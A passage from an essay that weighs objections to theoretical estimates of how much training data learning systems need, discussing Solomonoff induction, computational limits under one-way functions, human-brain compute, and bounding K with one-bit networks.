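The best counterargument is that headroom estimates hold hardware fixed, while most theorems about learning from few examples put no limit on computation. A reader of Knoche's essay made the same point about Solomonoff induction. If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can match the ideal learner on every source. In that case, 20 million tokens could be provably enough with unlimited compute, even if no data centre could ever manage with fewer than a trillion.

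Defenders can reply that natural data need not resemble a cipher. People learn language from limited data using, by the estimate above, about 10^24 FLOP, so at least that much efficiency is computationally possible. But this evidence again comes from the human brain, and it gives no reason to expect that the next four or ten orders of magnitude are equally accessible. Beyond human performance, the theorems show only that the information may be in the data.

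Another complaint is that people can use the ideals to justify any number, as the table of values for K shows. The same is true of seven guessed factors, but experiments can lower the upper bound on K. Suppose a network with 8 billion one-bit weights predicted as well as the 16-bit model. The list of all such networks is fixed before anyone sees the data, so K would be at most 8 billion bits, and 160 billion tokens would provably be enough, about a twelfth of what ordinary training uses. This guarantee would apply to a learner that has to consider 2^(8 billion) networks, so a forecaster could count the reduction as headroom in data but not in compute.
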